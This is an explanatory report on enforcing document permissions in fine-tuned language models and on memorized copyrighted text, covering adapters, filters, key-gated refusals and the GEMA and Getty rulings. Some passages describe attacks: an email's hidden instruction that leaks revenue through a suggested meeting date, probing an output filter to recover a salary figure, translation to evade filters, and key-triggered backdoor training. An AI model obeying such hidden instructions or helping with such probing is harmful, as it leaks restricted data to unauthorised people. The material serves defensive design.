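The privately trained VaultGemma did no better than guessing, so the zeros may partly reflect how little the models learned overall. The researchers used batches of only 64 examples, while Google used more than 500,000 sequences per batch to train VaultGemma. Noise does less harm in large batches, so a company with more computing power might lose less quality. Clipping without noise preserved accuracy, but Llama then leaked every detail that had 50 copies.

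Adding very little noise during private training preserves the model's quality but weakens the protection. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B with so little noise that the model predicted new text as well as an ordinary model. Membership inference could still detect planted texts that appeared only once in the training data.

Marek and colleagues recommend an ε below 0.1, because their membership attack still worked at ε = 8. Some of their results are hard to accept. A valid guarantee of ε = 0.1 should limit any such attack to an AUC of about 0.525, but they report 0.66 for full fine-tuning on Enron emails. The member and non-member texts may have differed in some way other than membership. Their LoRA results on the same emails don't have this problem, with an AUC of 1.00 without noise, 0.73 at ε = 8 and 0.52 at ε = 0.1.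 They also found that private fine-tuning mostly did not remove text memorized in pre-training.

Private training makes it harder for a model to learn any fact, secret or not. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on Wikipedia articles that were newer than its original training data. The private training protected each 512-token sequence. When the model wrote about AI topics from those articles, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after private training at ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9%, so private training had taught it nothing measurable about these topics. In a smaller test with invented facts, GPT-2 learned none of them at an ε of 13 or less, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes over the training data.

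A model that can't learn a fact after seeing it 900 times is unlikely to leak the pay range, but it also can't help the people who are allowed to know it. VaultGemma has a similar loss of knowledge: it scored 11.2% on a trivia test, while the ordinary Gemma 3 1B scored 39.8%.

### Checking the answer against a list

An output filter compares the model's answer with a list of protected text. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes a design that stores every run of 25 characters from the protected documents in a Bloom filter, a compact table that finds every stored item but occasionally gives a false match. The system then looks up each 25-character run of the answer and joins neighbouring matches into longer quotations, which it can remove or rewrite. The survey *SoK* (2023) covers another design, which works while the model is writing and replaces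 any token that would complete a match.

Such a filter catches every exact quotation above the set length, but small changes defeat it. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) reports that memorized code from GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, got past the assistant's own filter when the output had different capitals or spacing or small errors, sometimes without anyone asking for those changes. A filter can ignore capitals and spaces, but Bob could still get around it by asking for the policy in French, because a translation shares almost no runs of characters with the original. To catch that, the company would need a second model that compares meanings, which would sometimes miss a leak or block a harmless answer. The filter could also miss short facts. "£52,000 to £61,000" has only 18 characters, and a filter set to match runs that short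 would block many everyday phrases.

Even a filter that recognised every version of the policy would need to take into account who was asking. If the policy is on the list, the filter blocks the answer for both human resources and Bob; otherwise, both can see it. Bhatt and colleagues make the same point about data loss prevention tools, which scan outgoing text for sensitive patterns but can't determine whether an answer to Bob came from training data that he isn't allowed to read.

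### A filter that knows the user's permissions

Software could check Bob's answers against the documents he may not read. Most employees are barred from most of the archive. A separate Bloom filter for each user would be impractical, partly because standard Bloom filters don't allow deletions, so the company would have to rebuild a user's filter whenever that user gained access to a document. A shared index that lists which documents contain each run of text would work better. The software could look up the matching documents and check their ACLs. It would also have to allow any text that appears in at least one document Bob may read, or the standard confidentiality notice would cause it to block many of his answers.

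The index would need the text of every restricted document, including those the company has deleted from its store but not from the model's weights. The company would have to keep a copy of a withdrawn policy to stop the model from revealing it. Bob would also wait longer for each answer, because the system couldn't show him a sentence before checking it.

The filter's behaviour would itself reveal protected text. If a model with an exact-match filter outputs a sentence, that sentence can't be on the filter's list. Debenedetti and colleagues used this to test whether a text is on the list. They repeated the text several times in the prompt, so that a capable model would almost certainly copy it, and treated a failure to copy as a sign that the filter had blocked it. By attacking such filters, they recovered private encryption keys from a language model's training data. The method works even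 if the model never memorized the keys.

Bob could do the same with the pay policy. If he has a redacted copy, he knows the words before the missing figure. The phrase "senior analyst is £52,000" is 25 characters long, so he could ask the assistant to repeat it with each multiple of £1,000 from £30,000 to £80,000, which takes at most 51 requests, and see which one it refuses. Because the index covers the whole archive, he could also test guesses about documents that were never in the training data. The company could exempt anything Bob typed himself, since repeating it discloses nothing, but he could get around this by asking the model to add one to £51,999 and put the result in the sentence. Limiting the number of blocked answers per user would slow him down, but it would also affect colleagues whose ordinary questions set off the filter.

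## Can access rules be enforced on what a model has learned?

An output filter has to detect whether a finished answer contains something Bob may not read. A company can instead control which weights produce his answers. Software can select those weights based on his login before the model runs, so nothing he types affects the selection.

### A model for people who may read all of its training data

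Bhatt and colleagues propose the strictest version. When a company fine-tunes a public model on a set of documents, a user u may have the resulting model only if

u may read d, for every document d in the training set

This rule works even if the model reveals everything it has memorized. A permitted user who extracts a whole document word for word gets only what they could have opened anyway. The same holds if the model paraphrases the document, or if the user finds an attack that nobody has thought of yet. Filters and differential privacy, by contrast, lower the chance of a leak without ruling it out.

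The difficulty is choosing the documents. Bhatt and colleagues treat the company's permissions as a graph, with documents on one side, users or groups on the other, and a line wherever an ACL lets a user read a document. A safe choice is a biclique, which is a set of documents and a set of users in which every user has a line to every document.

Suppose a company has four documents and four employees. Everyone (A, B, C and D) may read D1. A, B and C may read D2, A and B may read D3, and only A may read D4. The rule permits these models, leaving out any that could take another document or another user for free:

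| Training documents | Who may use the model | Documents × users |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| D1, D2 | A, B, C | 6 |
| D1, D2, D3 | A, B | 6 |
| D1, D2, D3, D4 | A | 4 |

If D3 is the pay policy and Bob is employee C, he can use either of the first two models, since neither was trained on the policy. Each extra document makes the model more useful but reduces by one the number of employees who can use it. The company could build all four models, so that each employee has one trained on everything they may read. It would then train on D1 four times, D2 three times, D3 twice and D4 once. That is ten rounds of training on a document, compared with four for a single model for A.

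If an administrator already knows the audience, software only has to select the documents that all of those people may read. If no audience has been chosen, Bhatt and colleagues look for the biclique with the largest product, meaning the number of documents multiplied by the number of users. An exact search is too slow for a large archive, so they use a shortcut. The software starts from each distinct ACL, collects every document that all the people on it may read, and then adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. It discards results with too few users or documents and keeps the one with the largest product. In the example, two models tie with a product of six. Requiring at least three users would select the model trained on D1 and D2, and requiring at least three documents would select the one trained on a set that includes the pay policy.

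The shortcut can miss the best choice. Suppose one document is open to A, B and C, a second to A, B and D, and a third to A, B and E. The best model trains on all three documents and serves A and B, so the number of documents times the number of users is six. But no document has the ACL "A and B", so the software starts from the three longer lists. It finds only one document for each list of three users, which gives a product of three. Bhatt and colleagues expect such misses to be uncommon, because a few groups control most files in a typical company. They are more likely where employees often share files with individual colleagues.

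Microsoft offers a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, which lets companies fine-tune models on their own files. Bhatt and colleagues give no figures for how much of a customer's archive such a model covers or how many employees can use it, so it is hard to judge how restrictive the rule is in practice.

The rule also has to cover everyone who will see the output. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to an email from Bob that contains a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue and propose a meeting on the matching date. The draft suggests 7 May, Alice sends it without noticing anything odd, and Bob learns that the revenue is $7 million. To prevent this, Bhatt and colleagues require both Alice and Bob to be cleared for every document used to fine-tune the model and for every retrieved passage. If Bob works for another company, there may be no fine-tuned model that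 meets this requirement, and the assistant has to use a public one.

The guarantee covers only the documents the company added, and it assumes the base model is harmless. If the vendor's pre-training data included a leaked copy of the pay policy, Bob might extract it from either of the two models he is allowed to use. Fine-tuning on permitted files might make that easier, as it did for books that models had stopped reproducing.

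Permissions also change after training. If the company restricts D2 to A alone, B and C must stop using the model trained on it until somebody retrains the model without D2. The system therefore has to check the training set against current ACLs at every request. Giving more people access to a document never causes this problem, but a mistaken ACL does. A file accidentally shared with the whole company could go into the most widely used model, and correcting the ACL would not remove it.

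### Separate weights for each permission group

Training one model for one audience leaves much of the archive unused. A company can use more of it by training a separate adapter on each permission group's files and attaching only the adapters a user is cleared for. This still satisfies the strict rule, because every weight used to answer Bob comes either from the public model or from training on documents he may read.

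Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *AdapterSwap*, tested the idea on about a million web pages from 21 sites, treating each site as a permission group and training one LoRA adapter per site. When a query arrives, the software computes its embedding, ranks the adapters by how closely their training text matches the query, removes any that the user may not use, and attaches the best one left.

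To measure the effect, they gave the model the first half of each page and computed its perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a perplexity of 4 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The table compares a user who may use every adapter with one who may not use the adapter trained on the page being tested.

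| Base model | All adapters allowed | Relevant adapter blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 4.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 28.2 |

Blocking the adapter made the text much harder to predict. Some of that difficulty may come from attaching an adapter for the wrong site, since Fleshman and colleagues don't report the plain base models' scores. They also didn't try to extract any text. But the protection doesn't depend on these results, because a blocked adapter takes no part in the computation, so no prompt can draw on it.

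Separate adapters also reduce the retraining needed when permissions or documents change. If Bob moves out of a department, the software stops attaching that department's adapter for him, without any retraining. If the company withdraws a document, it retrains only the adapter that learned it, which Fleshman and colleagues found up to 80 times more efficient than fine-tuning on the whole collection. After such a removal, perplexity on the deleted pages rose from 1.4–2.9 to 11.9–25.8. For text that only the adapter had learned, retraining avoids the doubts about approximate unlearning, because the new adapter never trained on the deleted page.

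Other teams have built on the same separation. *AC-LoRA* stores each adapter with the embeddings of its training documents and selects adapters by the user's permissions and how similar those documents are to the question. *Secure LLM inference*, by Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues, describes an IBM framework that routes requests to adapters according to company policy and the user's role. Adapters can also give uncleared users partial answers. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) train different adapters for different levels of disclosure, so one user's key gives full answers and another's gives answers with personal details masked.

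### How would an auditor check the separation?

An engineer could still connect the wrong adapter to the wrong group. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, propose a test for such mistakes. They call a set of records that require the same credentials a security domain. An auditor logs in as a user cleared for one domain, asks questions about it, and then asks the same questions as a user cleared only for other domains. If access control works, the cleared user should get better answers. The average difference is the access advantage:

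E[ relv(answer to q as u) − relv(answer to q as v) ] ≥ α

Here q is a question about material that u may read and v may not, relv is a score from 0 to 1 for how much the answer reflects that material, and α is the smallest difference the auditor will accept.

Jayaraman and colleagues measure the advantage in two ways. The utility gap index is the difference in answer quality, such as the share of answers that match the reference word for word. The domain distinguishability index uses membership inference. The auditor attaches one domain's adapter and checks whether an attack can tell that domain's training texts from another's. An AUC near 1 is a good result here because it shows the adapter learned its own domain and not the other.

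They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five public datasets, each divided into three to ten domains. On four of the datasets, every attack had an average AUC of at least 0.93. The fifth, PubMedQA, was a harder test because they made its domains by grouping similar medical articles from a single source. With Llama, attacks that used only the fine-tuned model had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.90, while one that also used the original model as a reference reached 1.00. The utility gap on PubMedQA was close to zero, since an adapter trained on one group of medical articles was about as good at answering questions on another. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the gap reached about 0.5.

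For comparison, Jayaraman and colleagues trained a single adapter on all the domains and put a label such as "use domain 1" in front of each question. This gave almost no separation, even on ordinary questions with no attack. The average AUC was between 0.50 and 0.59, and the utility gap was near zero. They think the model learned to ignore the labels, which differed by only one or two tokens.

The access advantage measures a difference, however, which can be large even when information leaks. Suppose a bug attaches a weakened copy of the human resources adapter to every request. Human resources staff get 90% of questions about pay right, Bob gets 40%, and a model not trained on the files would get 5%. The utility gap is 0.5, far above the 0.2 that Jayaraman and colleagues consider sufficient for word-for-word accuracy, yet Bob is still learning a lot. An auditor should also compare Bob's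 score with that of a model not trained on the files.

The distinguishability index is also odd in that it gives higher scores for memorization. An adapter that has memorized its training texts scores well because it is easy to recognise, while one trained with differential privacy would probably score poorly even though it leaks less.

### Users with several clearances

Most employees belong to more than one group. The head of human resources may need an answer that draws on pay files, legal advice and the company budget. Jayaraman and colleagues compared three ways to serve such a user. The system can attach all the permitted adapters and average their effects, merge them beforehand into one adapter, or train a new adapter on the combined files. The table shows the utility gap in word-for-word accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B when each user is cleared for two domains.

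| Dataset | Adapters averaged | Adapters merged | Trained on combined files |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (questions on weapons) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 (news articles) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The gaps in the middle columns are small because the adapters interfered with one another and made the cleared users' answers worse, not because of a leak. An auditor who required a gap of 0.2 would therefore fail several of these systems even though they withheld everything they should. Averaging became unusable beyond two domains, and merging also got worse as the researchers added more. Fleshman and colleagues found similar interference when they averaged the two best-ranked adapters, which raised Mistral's perplexity from 1.9 to 34.8.

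Training on the combined files works best but can require many adapters. Ten domains have 1,023 combinations, and each needs its own training run. A company would train adapters only for the combinations its employees hold. In the example with D1 to D4 there are four, and their adapters use the same training sets as the four models in the biclique table. But an ordinary office archive may contain thousands of distinct ACLs, many covering one or two files that somebody shared with a colleague. Training an adapter for each of these small ACLs makes little sense, so the files they cover probably belong only in the retrieval store.

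Training a separate adapter for each domain also gives each adapter less data to learn from. With one adapter trained on all ten domains, Llama gave word-for-word correct answers to 17% of the SimpleQA questions it hadn't trained on, compared with 2% with separate adapters. On the much larger news dataset, the two approaches scored about the same. Isolation should therefore reduce accuracy most for small departments.

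### Can separate parts share general knowledge?

A pay policy contains a secret figure, but it also contains ordinary facts about how the company writes policies, which could help everyone. Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, in *DOMBA*, try to share the ordinary part. They train two models on documents from different access levels and combine their predictions with an average that stays close to the smaller value. One such average is the harmonic mean:

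combined score = 2pq / (p + q)

where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to the same next token. If one model trained on the pay policy and gives the correct figure a probability of 90%, while the other never saw it and gives 0.01%, the combined score is only about 0.02%. (The software then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1, which can raise that somewhat.) Both models know the company's standard phrases, so those keep a high score. The protection would fail if both halves of the training data contained the secret, for example because a manager in another department had quoted the figure in an email.

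*NoEsis* (Romijnders, Laskaridis and colleagues) uses differential privacy for the shared part of the model and a separate adapter for each domain. The paper points out that a modular model can still leak its source data if information passes between modules during training.

FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, applies separation to larger parts of a model. It is a mixture of experts, a model in which a small router sends each token to some of several blocks of weights, called experts. Developers normally train all the experts together, but with FlexOlmo each data owner trains an expert on its own data, alongside a frozen copy of a public model so that the parts will work together later. Whoever runs the finished model can include or leave out any expert without retraining. The developers tested models of up to 37 billion parameters on 31 tasks and found that adding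 the independently trained experts raised the public model's scores by an average of 41% in relative terms.

This design is meant for organisations that won't hand over their data, but a company could also use it to enforce permissions by leaving the human resources expert out of Bob's requests. That removes what the expert learned, but it doesn't stop anyone allowed to use the expert from extracting any document in its training data, so all of its users would still need clearance for all of those documents.

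### Teaching one model to withhold

A company that has already trained one model on all its documents may not want to retrain from scratch. Several teams have tried to teach such a model to answer some users and refuse others, but the restricted text remains in the weights that process every user's questions.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SUDOLM* (a different team from the two others led by a Liu), use a secret key of ten random tokens. An authorised user's request carries the key in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the question. Training uses pairs of answers and minimises

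loss = −log σ( β log[π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this training, β is a setting, y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one. When x includes the key, the preferred answer to a protected question is the detailed one. Without the key it is a refusal. In effect, the researchers build a backdoor and give authorised users the trigger.

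The tests used three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. In one experiment, the protected material was medical advice, and the models almost always answered when given the key and refused without it. In the other, the protected material was the details of 10% of the invented authors in the TOFU dataset, which is closer to a set of restricted files. Accuracy makes the results of this second experiment look better than they are, because only 400 of the 4,400 test questions were protected questions without the key. A model that answered everything would have scored 91%. The reported precision and recall imply that Llama 2 7B gave detailed answers to about 69 of those 400 questions (17%), Llama 3 8B to about 43 (11%) and Llama 2 13B to about 5 (1%).

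Liu and colleagues tested only one attack, guessing the key. They tried ten wrong keys of each of three lengths and report that the models refused every protected question, which is hard to reconcile with the 11 and 17%. Guessing is also the wrong threat to test, because Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token keys, and Bob would never guess the right one. He would more likely rephrase the question, ask for a story about a senior analyst's payslip, or type the first half of a sentence from the policy. The key also gives only two levels of access, and the company can't change the key without more training.

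*sudoLLM* (2025) slightly rewrites each query in a way that depends on who sent it, and trains the model to give sensitive information only when it detects the pattern for authorised users. In tests with jailbreaks that try to force the opening words of a reply, it held up better than ordinary safety training did. Its developers recommend it as an extra layer on top of other safeguards.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) identifies a weakness in all designs that put the password in the prompt. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model to behave as if it were unlocked, without learning the password. Bob can't do that if he can only type questions. But a later round of the company's own fine-tuning might weaken the refusals by accident.

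Khan's *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* uses software to scramble the model's internal numbers just before they become token probabilities if the user lacks the correct key. The user then receives a block message. This method relies less on training the model to obey, but if the key unlocks the whole model, the method works much like a login page. To protect one policy while still answering Bob's other questions, the system would have to recognise which questions concern the policy.

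A separate classifier may be better than the model that writes the answer at deciding whether a user's role permits that answer. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) compared classifiers that made this decision with models trained to make it as they wrote. The models that wrote answers were about 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate and refused more permitted requests. But even a good classifier checks only the question, not the source of the answer. It could approve a harmless request for a sample job advertisement, and the model could then fill in the salary from a restricted pay policy it had memorized.

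### Steering the model's activations

Some newer methods adjust the model's activations as it answers. In the simplest kind of steering, software adds a vector to a layer's activations:

a′ = a + s × v

where a is the original set of activations, v is a direction associated with some behaviour, such as refusing, and s sets the strength. For access control, the software would choose v according to the user's permissions. *Permit* (2026) intervenes on a model's representations in this permission-dependent way. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) handles several classes of permission without any further training, which would let a company change a user's class immediately.

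The second of these papers argues against dividing up a model's weights, on the grounds that privileged knowledge is almost impossible to separate cleanly from general ability. This is a fair objection to removing a document from a model that has already learned it, as experience with unlearning suggests. It is much weaker against adapters, because engineers separate the documents before training, so they don't have to find them in the weights afterwards.

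*No More, No Less* (2026) applies the security principle of least privilege, under which users get only the access a task requires. A monitor collects signals about a request, an allocator turns them into a privilege level, and an enforcer limits which of the model's internal computations the request can reach. The base weights don't change, so the company can reverse the restriction or set it differently for each user. If the allocator relies on the wording of a question, Bob may be able to change his privilege level by rewording it, whereas he can't alter a job role that comes from the company's login system. A privilege level is also a coarse way to enforce document permissions, since Bob and a colleague may need equally capable models and differ only in whether they may read one file.

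With any of these methods, the restricted text stays in the weights, so the intervention has to work for every wording Bob might try. Unlearning methods that passed tests with direct questions often failed when researchers sampled repeatedly or asked indirectly. Before relying on a steering method, a company needs to confirm that it withstands repeated sampling, indirect questions, prompts copied from the openings of real documents, and users who keep pressing after a refusal.

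### Keeping restricted text in the store

A company can avoid the problem by never training on restricted documents and leaving them in the retrieval store, where ordinary ACL checks apply. Changing an ACL then requires no retraining. In exchange, the company gives up whatever the model would have gained from training on the text.

Min, Gururangan and colleagues measured that cost in *SILO Language Models* (2023), though their concern was copyright. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters only on public-domain and permissively licensed text, and put riskier material, such as copyrighted books and news, in a store that the model consulted as it wrote. In the more successful of their two designs, the store holds a numerical summary of each position in the text together with the token that came next. The system finds the stored positions most similar to the current one and mixes their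 next tokens into the model's prediction:

P(next token) = λ × P_store + (1 − λ) × P_model

where λ sets how much weight the store gets. On kinds of text missing from its training data, the model alone did much worse than one trained on a broad collection that included copyrighted work. Adding the store closed about 90% of the gap. The measure was how well the model predicted text, which isn't the same as answering questions, and the model was tiny by today's standards. But the owner of a document could withdraw it by deleting its entries, and a company could attach an ACL to each entry in the same way.

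Bob's company has less to lose because its vendor's model has already learned general language and knowledge from a vast amount of text. The company gives up only what fine-tuning on its own restricted files would add. In *RAG vs Fine-tuning* (2024), Balaguer and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised accuracy on questions about agriculture by more than six percentage points, and adding retrieval raised it by another five. Bhatt and colleagues cite this work as evidence that fine-tuning embeds specialist knowledge more effectively than retrieval, but it also shows that retrieval can recover a good deal of the lost accuracy. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023) tested models of about 7 billion parameters and found that retrieval consistently beat fine-tuning on plain text, both for facts already in the models' training data and for new ones.

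Retrieval has drawbacks that accuracy scores don't measure. Fleshman and colleagues note that each of their adapters learned from more than 50 million tokens on average, far more than fits in a model's context, and that reading retrieved passages slows every answer. Retrieval works well for a question about one clause of the pay policy, but less well for a task that draws on conventions spread across thousands of files, such as drafting a contract in the legal department's usual style.

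A company can often get that style from unrestricted files. In the example, it could fine-tune one model on D1, which everyone may read, and leave D2, D3 and D4 in the store. All four employees could then use the same model, and each could still ask about every document they are cleared for. The training set might contain templates, style guides and published reports, but it should not contain the assistant's conversation logs, since these can quote restricted documents.

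## What do memorized copies mean for licensed content?

A newspaper that charges for its articles is in much the same position as human resources at Bob's company. Its website checks for a subscription before showing an article, as the retrieval system checks an ACL before using a document. But if a model has memorized the article, someone without a subscription may get the text by asking the model. The newspaper could also lose income from selling AI companies permission to use its articles.

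### Two permissions a publisher can sell

A training licence lets a developer train a model on content, which puts the text into the weights, where it stays. A grounding licence lets the developer fetch the content when a user asks a question and use it as context for that one answer. A developer needs the text only once to train on it, so a fixed fee suits a training licence. Under a grounding licence, the licensor can charge for each use.

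One contract can license content for both display and training. In May 2025, The New York Times Company announced a multi-year agreement that lets Amazon show summaries and short excerpts of its journalism in products such as the Alexa assistant, and also train Amazon's own models on it. The Wall Street Journal later reported a price of $20 million to $25 million a year. The announcement did not include a separate price for each permission or a rule for what happens to the trained models when the agreement ends.

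People Inc., a large American magazine publisher, agreed in November 2025 to join a Microsoft marketplace that pays publishers when AI products use their content. Its chief executive, Neil Vogel, called this arrangement "a la carte" and the company's earlier deal with OpenAI "all-you-can-eat". Under a flat fee, the publisher earns the same whether an answer comes from a fetched article or from the model's memory, but when it is paid per use, the source can greatly affect its income.

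Legal and medical publishers have mostly announced deals for grounding. In June 2025 LexisNexis, which sells access to case law, agreed to let users of the legal assistant Harvey get answers based on its collection and checked against its citation service. OpenEvidence, an assistant for doctors, agreed in 2025 with the publishers of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* to use their articles in its answers. Lawyers and doctors need to see the source of an answer and know that it is current, and retrieval can provide both.

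An earlier contract shows that publishers can address memorization directly. In late 2024, HarperCollins offered its authors a three-year deal to license their books for training for $5,000 per title, split between author and publisher. The terms that authors made public limited the model's output to 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book's text. This limit restricts what users see, but the model could still have memorized more of the book.

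### Terms that software can read

Most websites will never negotiate with Amazon, so several groups have written licence terms that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, can process automatically. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard backed by publishers and web companies, reached version 1.0 in December 2025. It has separate labels for training a model, supplying text as input to an answer, and ordinary search. A site can allow one use and forbid another, or ask for payment per crawl or each time an AI system uses its content to produce an answer.

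The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, started a working group on AI preferences in 2025. Under its drafts, a site can ask developers not to train on its pages by attaching a short statement, such as "Content-Usage: train-ai=n". The statement is a request and doesn't include a price. The group found it harder to agree on how to describe content that a model uses only while answering.

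That difficulty matters to anyone who wants to sell the permissions separately. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, mentions a shared signal that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect. Sites place it in robots.txt, the file that lists which pages crawlers may visit. The signal covers training but not grounding, so a publisher that wants to refuse training and charge for grounding would need another way to state its terms for grounding.

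These signals also apply only to the publisher's own pages. A widely read article soon appears in quotations, on forums and on pirate sites, whose owners are unlikely to copy the publisher's licence terms. Models memorize repeated text most readily. Adding a signal today also cannot remove an article from a model that has already trained on it.

### When an answer comes from memory

Memorization could undermine a grounding licence in several ways. First, a model may give non-subscribers text that the publisher sells. Researchers have extracted long passages of copyrighted books from commercial chatbots, and The New York Times alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft that OpenAI's models memorized its articles. It is well documented that models can recite protected text, but we can only infer whether ordinary readers use chatbots to get such text often enough to cost a newspaper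 subscriptions.

Payment per retrieval also misses answers that involve no retrieval. As an invented example, suppose a publisher earns one cent each time an assistant fetches one of its articles. In one month, users ask a million questions that those articles could answer. The assistant runs a search for 900,000 and answers the other 100,000 directly:

payment = 900,000 × $0.01 = $9,000

If the model had searched every time, the publisher would have earned $10,000. But the publisher isn't necessarily owed the missing $1,000, because the model may have learned the same facts from an encyclopedia or a competing newspaper. The publisher would have trouble showing where the model learned them, since tests for whether a model trained on a particular article are unreliable.

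It is documented that models often answer from memory when retrieval supplies nothing. The resulting loss of licence income is inferred, and no public accounts from a licensed service show how large it is. A developer that pays for each retrieval has a financial reason to make its assistant search less often. The wording of RSL's payment per use could cover answers from memory, but somebody would have to count those uses, and a log of fetched pages would not include them.

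The loss should vary by type of content. A model can't have memorized this morning's news, so an assistant has to fetch it. A publisher's archive is more exposed, especially famous articles that other sites have copied. Much-quoted court opinions and medical guidelines are also more exposed, and answering from memory about them is risky for the user. A doctor who asks about a dose could get the figure from an old edition of a guideline, even though the licensed store holds the current one.

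When a grounding licence expires, the developer can delete the publisher's articles from its store and stop fetching new ones. But if it also trained a model on them, whatever the model memorized stays in the weights. A similar situation arose in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by book authors, though that case began with piracy rather than a licence. The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated book files it downloaded, but does not require it to withdraw the models it had trained.

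An ordinary clause requiring the developer to "delete all copies" on termination may therefore leave the model's weights in place, and they are the most lasting copy if they count as one at all. A publisher could license training only for named models with a retirement date, or charge for as long as a model remains in service. It could also ask the developer to confine training on the publisher's articles to a separate adapter or expert that can be detached later. These three options are inferences about what a careful contract would contain, and the public descriptions of the Amazon, Microsoft, LexisNexis and OpenEvidence deals mention none of them.

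### What AI companies reply

Developers have a good answer to part of this, because copyright protects the way a writer expresses facts but not the facts themselves. If a newspaper reveals that a company plans to close a factory, a rival newspaper may report the plan in its own words, and so may a chatbot. Most answers from memory restate facts in this way, so a publisher that wants payment for them is asking for more than copyright gives it.

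They also point out that models recite very little of what they trained on. *Gemini chatbot does not memorize copyrighted articles, Google tells EU judges* (Preiss, 2026) reports that Google's lawyers told the EU's highest court that Gemini doesn't store or reproduce protected news articles. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) mentions a regurgitation rate of 0.00012%, which the parties to litigation dispute. If that means 1.2 answers in a million, a service that gave a billion answers a day would still recite training text in about 1,200 of them.

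A low average is consistent with what researchers have found, but it doesn't help the owner of a work that a model has memorized. It also doesn't settle whether the weights of a model that can recite a work are a copy of that work, even when nobody asks for it. That legal question affects every developer.

If a model's weights are a copy of the licensed documents it has memorized, a developer may infringe each time it installs the model on another server or lets someone download it, even if no user sees the text. Courts can order a party to stop making or storing infringing copies, and in some countries to destroy them. If the weights are not a copy, the copyright owner has to show that copying happened during training or in an answer.

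### Munich and London

Two courts reached opposite results within a week of each other in November 2025. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, had found that ChatGPT would reproduce song lyrics, some exactly and some with small changes. It sued OpenAI over nine songs, including Helene Fischer's "Atemlos". The Munich Regional Court upheld the claim, and *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains its reasoning.

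European law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form". The court held that memorized lyrics met this description because the model contained them in a form that could be reproduced, and a user could make them visible through the chat window. As evidence, GEMA compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers to simple requests, such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos". The court found this sufficient, although GEMA didn't know exactly what OpenAI had trained on. It did not accept OpenAI's objection that ChatGPT only strings together likely words and doesn't always give the same answer.

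OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which means using software to find patterns in large amounts of text. The exception lets people copy works they can lawfully access for this purpose, unless the owner has opted out. The court accepted that it covers collecting text and converting it for training, but not that it covers copies that end up in the model, because those copies don't serve to prepare any analysis. The court also found that the songwriters had not consented simply by publishing their songs.

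The court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. Responsibility might shift to a user who goes to great lengths to provoke such output, but not to one who simply asks for a chorus. The court ordered OpenAI to pay damages and to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells's case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the order also forbids OpenAI to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany.

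OpenAI can't remove the nine lyrics from its model by deleting files. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court recognised this difficulty but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. The law firm suggests combining filters, licences and retraining for later versions. Filters would stop users from seeing the lyrics, but by the court's reasoning the model would still contain them.

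Some lawyers think the court was too quick to infer from the model's answers that its weights contain a copy of the lyrics. According to the law firm Freshfields, the court reasoned that OpenAI trained on the lyrics and users could get them out, which couldn't be a coincidence, so there had to be a copy inside. Freshfields objects that this treats a metaphor, "memorization", as a legal finding. When the request contains none of the lyrics, it is sound to infer that the weights encode them, but whether the law should call such an encoding a copy remains open.

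Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that Stability had brought an infringing copy into the country by making the finished model available there. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but found that Stable Diffusion's weights were not one because they didn't store Getty's pictures and never had.

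The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* warns against treating them as simple opposites, since the evidence was different. The Munich judges could read the lyrics the model had output. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* considers how easily the lyrics could be extracted central to the German ruling, and adds that the two countries define reproduction differently. If Getty had shown that a short prompt produced one of its photographs, the UK judge would have faced a harder question.

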